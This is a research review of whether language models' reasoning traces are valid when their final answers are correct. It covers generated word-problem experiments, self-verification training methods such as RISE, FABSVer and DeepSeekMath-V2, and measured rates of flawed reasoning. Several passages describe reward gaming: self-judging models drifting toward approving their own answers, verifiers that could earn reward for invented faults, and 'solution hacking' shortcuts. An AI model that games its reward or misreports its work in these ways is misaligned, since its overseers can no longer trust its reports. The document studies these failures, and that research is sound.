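In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The solver must find how many organs a salt marsh has, doing all arithmetic modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23.

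| Quantity | Depends on | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Nothing (given) | 18 | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | Ilea per manatee | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Manatees per marsh | Copy | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | Salivary glands and ilea per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | Manatees per marsh, organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

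The "depends on" column describes the problem's dependency graph, in which arrows point to each quantity from the ones needed to compute it. No arrow leads from the walruses towards the answer, so a good solution leaves them out. The problem doesn't define the two organ totals, so the model has to work them out from the hierarchy of marshes, animals and organs.

Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can check a trace line by line. The trace must define every name before using it, use exactly the inputs the graph gives for each step, get the arithmetic right, and define the requested quantity in its last line. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails. Adding manatees per marsh to ilea to get organs per manatee fails because the step uses the wrong quantity, even though the sum is still 21 + 18. The checker doesn't look at how a step combines its inputs, so a trace can pass when a step uses the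 right quantities but multiplies the wrong ones together.

Puduppully and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by its number of operations. The manatee problem has five. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps, and tested the models on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
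|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Within the training range, correct answers almost always had valid traces. On problems eight operations beyond that range, nearly a third of correct answers had invalid traces. Training for twice as long hardly changed this. A second run scored about ten points lower at 23 operations, but the same share of its correct answers had valid traces.

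At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 352 of them the trace didn't parse, which even a stray capital letter in a variable's name can cause. Another 377 used a wrong input. In 234 of these the wrong input or the step's result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Only 20 had a wrong value that carried through to the final step and still produced the right answer. Zeros are so common in these problems that always answering 0 would score about 15%.

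The 31.6% therefore includes many slips that would matter less elsewhere. Without the traces that didn't parse, it would be about 17%. The remaining traces are still invalid, because a step that uses the wrong quantity doesn't justify its result. Almost all of them look fine until a reader compares them with the problem.

### Swapped and jumbled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces from other problems. When asked about a shark's bones, one of these models wrote about canned peas and chicken wings and then gave the correct answer, 11. They trained other models on traces with the tokens of the opening sentences shuffled, and these models learned to write a jumbled block followed by normal sentences. Only the model in the first row of the table below wrote a valid trace.

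| Traces in training data | Accuracy up to 15 operations | At 15 | At 20 | At 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 75% of sentences jumbled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
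| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that wrote no trace did better than the 82% average for swapped traces. Most of the problems in that average are short, and the network can apparently solve those in a single pass. On longer problems, the swapped model did little better than always answering 0. Irrelevant traces did not help here, whereas in the maze experiment they had raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder word problems need more steps in sequence, while unfamiliar mazes only rearrange a grid of fixed size.

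The jumbled traces are better evidence that text can be useful without being valid. With 30% of sentences jumbled, the model scored 74.9% at 15 operations, three times the score of the model without traces. In one example, two readable sentences each use a value from the jumbled block, 13 and 22, and both values are correct. The model could therefore use information in the block that a reader could not recover. But the rest of that trace is a readable derivation with correct arithmetic. "No valid traces" means that no trace passed a strict check of its whole text, and a person could still follow much of that text.

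Ye and colleagues had also taken the lack of unnecessary steps in their models' solutions as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that the training traces had no unnecessary steps either. After training on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the model's traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% before.

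They also kept the text of a problem and changed the question, for instance to ask about salivary glands instead of organs per marsh. The original model usually selected what the new question needed. It sometimes continued towards the old target, but these unneeded steps appeared in only 3.7% of its correct answers at 20 operations, and in 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant sentences.

### How far the results reach

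The iGSM models learned entirely by imitation, so their results show that a correct answer can follow an invalid trace, but not that answer rewards cause this. The results also satisfy the theorem's main condition. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. Models that learned from valid traces also did far better on longer problems than those that learned from swapped or heavily jumbled ones. If traces only gave a model more time to compute, their content shouldn't matter this much.

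A model may also have done useful computation even when its trace is invalid. It may have reached the answer by a sound route that it didn't write down, or used the text in a way that the checker doesn't recognise. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), covering the dispute, describes traces as not necessarily "either meaningful or causal". A trace can be causal without being meaningful, since the jumbled blocks were unreadable and still affected the answer. Testing whether an answer depends on its trace takes other experiments, such as those of Yu and colleagues.

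Puduppully and colleagues call their conclusions "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter. They conclude that correct answers, valid traces and features such as economy can occur without one another, and that the link between correctness and validity weakens on problems unlike the training data. They did not measure whether traces faithfully record the model's computation, and they warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to the most capable ones.

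Evidence from ordinary school maths problems is more favourable to traces, as one model's correct answers usually came with a working method. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) treats each trace as a procedure that should still work when the numbers in the problem change. Among the model's 1,500 traces for GSM8K problems, those with a correct answer also predicted the answer to the changed problem 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for those with a wrong answer.

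In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Although they are from the same Arizona State group, they found that rewarding answers reduced the errors in the steps. On problems that both the original and the trained model solved, up to 96% of the trained model's solutions had no detected error, more than for the original. Samineni and colleagues caution that an argument with no visible errors may still not be valid. The measurement is also weak, because GPT-4o looked for the errors and was right on only 57.8% of a set that people had labelled.

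Kambhampati and colleagues also say that no theory causally connects the meaning of the steps with the solution. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) offer such a theory for a very simple case in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. Their model is given two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must output the end of the chain containing the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can do this for chains of every length without writing intermediate steps.

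Several strategies earn nearly the full reward, including one that wanders back and forth along the chain for a long time. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer model trained on the final answer alone still learns to walk the chain point by point, provided that enough training examples start near the end. Without those easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as chains grow. Here the learning process constrained the steps even though the reward did not. The proof covers a simplified network on one task, and unlike short iGSM problems, that task can't be solved by skipping the steps.

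There is no checker for large models' reasoning like the ones for mazes and manatees, and researchers disagree even about how readable that reasoning is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another model trained on answer rewards, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were easier to read. The illegible traces would fit Kambhampati and colleagues' prediction that traces may become less interpretable with more training on answer rewards. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 experiment with the same code and a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. At least some of the gibberish may therefore have come from how the first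 company ran the model, not from how DeepSeek trained it.

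## The view that models must be rewarded for checking their steps

If rewarding answers does not constrain the steps, one remedy is to reward checking as well. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues for this and comes from DeepSeek, the company behind R1. It notes that right answers can come from bad reasoning and that a theorem often has no final answer to match. It also reports that models trained on answers often label invalid proofs valid, even proofs with obvious flaws.

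Shao and colleagues believe that language models can learn to find faults in a proof without seeing a reference solution, since people can do so. They add that a proof is more likely to be valid if a long search finds no faults. A reliable checker would be especially useful on open problems, which have no reference solution.

However, "training a model to verify itself" can mean different things. In several systems, the model learns to predict whether its final answer will pass the answer check. In DeepSeekMath-V2, it learns to find faults in a written proof, and only this second kind of training makes the reward depend on the steps.

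### Rewarding verdicts on answers

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, introduced a method called RISE to address what they call superficial self-reflection, meaning rechecks that don't reliably catch mistakes. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program scores each solution: 1 if the boxed final answer matches the reference, −0.5 if it doesn't, and −1 if there is no boxed answer.
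3. The training code puts some of these solutions into a fixed prompt, which explains the scoring rule and asks the model for a short critique and a score.
4. The program compares the model's score with the one from step 2. A match earns 1 and a mismatch −0.5.
5. A single update reinforces both the successful solutions and the successful critiques.

The update uses PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that compares each response with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 competition problems, with 128 checking prompts for every 1,024 problems. For comparison, they trained the same models on the answer reward alone.

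The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. If a model approved all its own solutions, its verification accuracy would equal its share of correct answers. The last column shows the verification accuracy it would get by rejecting them all.

| Model and training | Correct answers | Verification accuracy | Score for rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, answer reward only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
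| 1.5B, RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B, answer reward only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3B, RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B, answer reward only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| 7B, RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

Much of the smallest model's rise from 26.8% to 74.5% could come from switching from approving nearly every solution to rejecting many of them. The first figure is close to what the model would score by approving everything, and the second is just below what it would score by rejecting everything. But RISE did teach it some ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. On MATH500, where the smallest model answered about half the problems correctly, it judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, while approving everything or rejecting everything would have scored below 55%. The two larger models also beat both of these strategies on average.

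The gains in solving were small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference in reasoning with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. The 7B model trained on answers alone answered 222, and its check was that 222 is even and its digits add up to a multiple of 3. That makes 222 a multiple of 6, not 30. The RISE model answered 2220, which is correct, and its check was that 2220 ends in 0 and has a digit sum of 6. This check is better, but it shows only that 2220 is a multiple of 30, not that it is the smallest one with those digits.

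### What the label records

RISE grades each verdict against the solution's score from step 2, which depends only on the answer. Suppose the model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. A critique that rejects the solution because the cancellation is invalid earns −0.5, while one that approves the solution earns 1. Training therefore discourages the model from rejecting unsound solutions that reach the correct answer.

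In the earlier example of 100 responses, 14 had a correct answer with an invalid trace, and three had a wrong answer with a valid trace. A perfect judge of validity would disagree with the labels on those 17 responses, while a checker that ignored the steps, correctly solved each problem itself and compared the answers would match all 100 labels.

The reward also depends only on the score a critique gives, not on its explanation. Liu and colleagues show a critique in which their 7B model lists four errors in a geometry solution and scores the solution −0.5. The critique would earn the same reward if all four errors were imaginary.

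### Training only on checking

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used the same kind of label but trained some models on nothing else. At each training step, the model answers a batch of questions, and a program labels each answer by whether it matches the reference. The training code discards questions that the model never answers correctly, then selects equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers for the model to judge. A model that always gives the same verdict is therefore right only half the time, so it can't easily gain by rejecting every answer, a problem that complicates RISE's results.

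Three Qwen2.5 models were trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, once on solving and once on checking. The last column of the table shows how well each model judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model and training | Correct answers, six benchmarks | Tokens per response | Accuracy judging another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B, checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
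| 3B, solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B, checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B, solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B, checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check solved problems about as well on average as models trained to solve them, and they wrote shorter responses. Some individual results differed more. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 18.1% after training on solving and 11.7% after training on checking.

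Training models to solve problems did not reliably make them better at checking. It left the smallest model's checking accuracy almost unchanged, lowered the 3B model's from 59.8% to 55.2%, and raised the 7B model's from 64.5% to 68.8%. The results for the two smaller models support the view that checking needs its own reward. The 7B result supports it much less, since training directly on checking raised accuracy by only 0.7 points more. Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two kinds of training closes with size.

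The researchers suggest that learning to check improves solving by making the model better at noticing errors as it reasons. When they gave the models partial solutions with planted mistakes, the model trained on checking recovered more often. But part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation, since deciding whether an answer is right often requires solving the problem. The paper describes the input for checking as a question and an answer, and lists the reasoning trace separately, so the model may have had few steps to inspect.

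Chen and colleagues also alternated between phases of training on solving and training on checking. This beat training on solving alone at all three model sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points on average.

### Solver and checker in one model

When one network both writes solutions and judges them, its reward can rise in ways that have little to do with better reasoning. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) had the model write its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer in a single response, which cut training time to 51–71% of RISE's. The reward is 1 for a correct answer with an accurate verdict, 0.5 for a correct answer with an inaccurate verdict, 0.25 for a wrong answer that the model calls wrong, and 0 otherwise.

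Early in training, the models tended to call all their answers correct. Pan and colleagues describe this as free-riding, because the verdicts became more accurate only as the answers improved. The reward scheme itself also favours approval. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, approving it earns $p$ on average, while rejecting it earns

$$0.5p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.25p$$

Approval is the better choice whenever $p$ is above one third. The models became more discriminating later, when their answers were improving more slowly. The 1.5B model's verification accuracy reached 79.8%, compared with the 73.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

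Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a model to write programs and to compare them in pairs, giving each program a score that the training code converts to a scale from 0 to 1. Tests determine which programs are actually correct. Singh and colleagues identify two ways in which this training can collapse:

- **Middling scores.** The model gives every program a score near 0.5, which is never badly wrong and tells a user nothing. They prevented this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth.
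- **Empty programs.** If both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may start writing empty ones, because they are easy to reject. They therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

With these safeguards, a model that used half its training attempts for comparisons outscored one that used them all for programming by 2.7 to 8.7 points on three benchmarks. This gain in problem solving is larger than RISE's, although the model, subject and method all differ.

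These systems all take their labels from outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines the use of the model's own verdicts as the reward. With a separate verifier, the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that score higher. When the writer and the verifier share parameters, the reward also rises if the verifier becomes more lenient, and ordinary training does not favour better responses over leniency. The model can then drift towards approving almost everything. In a run without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by roughly 19 points in 400 steps.

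### Grading a written proof

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a model to find where an argument goes wrong, which a verdict on the answer doesn't show. The method builds on the observation that a model that can't reliably criticise a solution from scratch can find the gaps when it also sees a reference solution. It trains the model to give similar feedback without the reference, and also rewards verdicts that match the result of the answer check.

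DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't use an answer check at all. Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts grade model-written proofs of contest problems on a three-level scale:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified.
- **0.5** for a proof whose overall logic is sound but which has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

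A proof can't get full marks if it relies on a published result without proving that result. If a problem asks for a number, the solution must also prove that the number is right, so a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes would fail.

They then trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, a correctly formatted response earned

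$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

For a failed proof, for example, a score of 0 earned a reward of 1, a score of 0.5 earned 0.5, and a score of 1 earned 0.

This reward had a loophole because it did not depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof fails because it assumes what it is meant to prove. A verifier that scored it 0 for a nonexistent arithmetic error would still earn full reward. RISE has the same weakness because it does not grade critiques.

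To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the faults an analysis reports exist and whether they justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score based entirely on invented faults should earn little or no reward.

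The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Training therefore achieved its immediate aim, but if the meta-verifier has blind spots, the verifier may have learned to exploit them.

Another experiment gives some independent support. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used expert judgements of validity to train a verifier for university-level proofs, then tested it on 94 proofs left out of training.

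| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 72.1% | 66.1% |

Rewarding the reasons helped, but most of the improvement in catching invalid proofs came from rewarding the verdict alone. Even this simpler reward targets the steps, because the verdict is about whether the proof is valid, not whether its answer is correct. Reasons also matter when measuring verifiers. When Kong and colleagues required sound reasons as well as the right verdict, the share of invalid proofs handled correctly fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across 11 models.

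### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Shao and colleagues then trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they had the generator write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of it, using the same three-level scale. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the generator gives it $s'$, and the meta-verifier gives the analysis a grade of $m$, a correctly formatted response earns

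$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table works through six cases, assuming that the analysis gets the top grade, $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the self-analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
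| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

A failed proof earns 0.24 if the generator accurately marks it as failed and nothing if the generator marks it as perfect. A correct proof earns more than either, 0.76, even if the generator wrongly marks it as failed. Unlike FABSVer's scheme, this one doesn't favour approval. If a proof will score either 1 or 0, calling it correct is the better choice only when it is more likely to score 1.

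GRPO can magnify the small weight of 0.24. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem fail and the generator accurately marks four of them as failures. If only correct answers were rewarded, the generator would learn nothing from this problem. With the self-assessment reward, the four accurate responses earn 0.24 and the rest earn 0. The resulting advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for four successes and 12 failures under a simple reward of 1 or 0. On problems that are too hard for the generator, training can therefore depend entirely on self-assessment.

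As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert grading slowed, so Shao and colleagues began labelling new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof is labelled 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

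They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if every analysis misses a fault in a proof, the invalid proof is labelled 1 and the next verifier learns to approve it.

### Contest results and what followed

For its hardest tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones to fix the faults it had found, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest where the best human score that year was 90.

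Those results were landmarks in November 2025, but other systems have since surpassed them. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores at the 2026 IMO.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the training method of another 2026 entry. The system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The team trained one of the system's three models by reinforcement learning with a reward that largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's, but they put all the weight on the proof and none on the self-analysis.

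A system can therefore reach gold without a reward for self-assessment. But the Nemotron system differs in many other ways, so its result doesn't show that the reward is useless. It also relies heavily on checking. Another of its models learned partly from 236,360 examples of proof verification, and the system uses a panel of 16 judgements to decide when to stop searching. Shao and colleagues don't report a version of their model trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to their results. The contests provide better evidence for using a verifier than for rewarding a model's assessment of its own work.

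### Errors that the verifiers share

A learned verifier can approve an invalid proof, and repeating the check doesn't always help. Moshkov and colleagues examined 25 proofs of practice problems that their panel of three Nemotron models had accepted unanimously. A jury of three models from other companies gave 23 of them full marks and took one point off another for a minor formality. The last proof got 0. It relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. Each Nemotron model had judged this proof eight times and given it full marks every time.

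Requiring unanimity also leads the panel to reject correct proofs. On a deliberately difficult sample of 300 proofs, it rejected 81.3% of the correct ones and accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones. Both figures were calculated by taking the jury's grades as the truth, so neither would reflect errors that the jury and the panel share.

Human graders at the official contest gave the system 30 points. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32 at the deadline, and the outside jury of models later arrived at a similar figure. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that the human graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably a blind spot shared by model-based verifiers, not random noise in their own verifier.

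### The trace behind the proof

Even a perfect verifier would not show whether the reasoning that led to a proof is sound, because it grades only the finished proof. DeepSeekMath-V2 is instructed to give a final response with two parts, a solution and a self-evaluation. The reward applies to those parts but not to the long reasoning the model produces before writing them.

This may not matter to someone who only wants a sound proof, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. But the argument that rewarding answers doesn't constrain the steps still applies to the trace. The model could cancel the sixes in 16/64 while thinking, get 1/4, and then write a proof that divides the top and bottom by 16. The verifier would correctly give that proof full marks, and training would reinforce the cancellation along with the proof.

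## How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

A person or another model usually has to read a solution to judge its steps, except in mazes and generated word problems. Published rates of flawed reasoning among correct answers range from about 1% to more than 50%, largely because researchers chose different problems and counted different things as flaws.

### Six kinds of flawed success

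In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward based only on its final answers. Four people with substantial training in mathematics then read its four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. They sorted the solutions that had correct answers but unsound reasoning into six kinds.

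| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 (it turns out to be 2) | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Checks that $n^2 + n$ is even for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | After several confused steps, writes the correct $x = 1003$ with no justification | 21 |
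| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. A solution that divides by $x$ may need only one more line, while cancelling the sixes does not justify the answer at all.

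The table covers 131 correct answers with flawed reasoning. In a separate comparison with a model judge, the readers marked the reasoning as flawed in 152 of the model's 403 correct answers, or 38%. There is no matching count for the model before training, so these figures can't show whether the answer reward made flawed reasoning more or less common.

The rate varied widely by benchmark. For this model and a second version that Yuan and colleagues trained to satisfy marking schemes, combined, readers found flawed reasoning behind 14% of correct answers on MATH500, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

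One problem shows how broad the count is. In each round, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up 2 and reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds it is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model trained on answers undid the moves in reverse order but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return the point to where it was.

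The second version proved that two rounds cancel out and correctly concluded that six rounds change nothing. While rechecking, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Yuan and colleagues treat both solutions as flawed successes. But the second solution's argument is complete without the faulty recheck, so the error doesn't invalidate the trace.

Yuan and colleagues suspected that miracle steps occur when the model recalls an answer it can't derive. To test this, they had the model answer each question without writing any steps and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the miracle steps, compared with 63% of the other flawed successes.

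This fits the memory explanation, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a correlation. An answer could also be on the list because it is easy to guess, or because the network can work it out in a single pass. If the test used the 21 miracle steps in the table, the gap is about four solutions.

They then tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 tries, but never with sound reasoning. Each of the four wrote one solution per question, and people graded the solutions.

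| Model | Correct answers | With flawed reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These rates are little guide to ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues picked the questions because they lead models to correct answers through flawed reasoning, and newer models have replaced all four models tested. They also note that o4-mini wrote very short solutions, which may have made its reasoning look worse than it was.

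One of the questions is how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy $(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$. A sound solution can apply the inequality $x + y \ge 2\sqrt{xy}$ to each bracket, which shows that the left side is at least $32ab$, with equality only when $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. There is therefore exactly one pair. Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, failed to find others and declared it the only one. GPT-5 overlooked a case in which a denominator is zero. Each error counts as one flaw, although GPT-5's argument was probably much closer to a proof.

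### Competition problems and proofs

Human readers found flaws at an even higher rate on problems not chosen to provoke them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people.

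| Source of problems | Correct answers | With sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 of 59 | 28 |
| High-school olympiad problems from an online forum | 52 of 56 | 30 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 31 | 0 |
| All | 117 of 146 | 58 |

Half of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, including all 13 correct answers to IMO problems. An IMO problem that asks for a value usually also requires a proof that the value is right, but a solver can guess the value from small cases without proving it. Guo and colleagues counted unjustified conclusions as errors, so a correct guess with a gap in its proof counted as flawed. The main error was guessing in 34% of the flawed solutions and a logical fallacy in 60%. Both models predate the systems that reached gold-medal level by training on proofs.

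Other models' accuracy fell much less when they had to justify their answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) presents human verdicts on more than 5,000 model-written proofs, some for problems with final answers. Counting a final answer as correct only if its proof was valid lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by just 8%, but lowered that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. On Yuan and colleagues' 32 questions, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers had flawed reasoning. The way those questions were selected probably explains much of the difference between Gemini's two results, though the graders and instructions differed too.

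The drop was much larger for inequalities. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can find the best bound in an olympiad-level inequality or identify the relation between two expressions. When four language-model judges also checked the steps, accuracy fell by up to 65.5%, and o1 scored below 10%. A large gap is unsurprising, because trying a few numbers can reveal the right bound or relation without proving it. But each judge looked for different faults, so their false alarms can add up.

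### Shortcuts on frontier science questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and included physics and chemistry. It looked for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the correct answer but uses a shortcut at the step the problem is meant to test. The model may search numerically, guess a formula, or recall an answer and check only that it fits.

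Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. Ren and colleagues used these labels to tune a panel of three model judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel then judged 3,528 solutions to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions from many subjects.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Votes needed to flag |
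|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 2 of 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 2 of 3 |
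| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 2 of 3 |

The last column matters because no model judged its own solutions. For the three models on the panel, both remaining judges had to agree, so their solutions were less likely to be flagged. Gemini's 8.2% may therefore be too low compared with the others. Ren and colleagues conclude that the rate rises steeply as models get weaker, but this pattern depends mostly on the two weakest models. Among the other nine, accuracy predicts the rate poorly.

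Some of the flagged solutions may also be valid. In one example, the problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so if the primality tests and the multiplication are right, they prove the answer. The study therefore partly measures whether a model used the intended kind of method, rather than whether its steps justify the answer.

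The panel also missed 39% of the shortcuts in the solutions that experts had labelled, and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues argue that their rates are lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. That holds for their sample, where experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions. But with the same error rates, the panel would overestimate the share of solutions with shortcuts if the true share were below about 30%. If 10% used shortcuts, it would flag about 21%. Its false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems.

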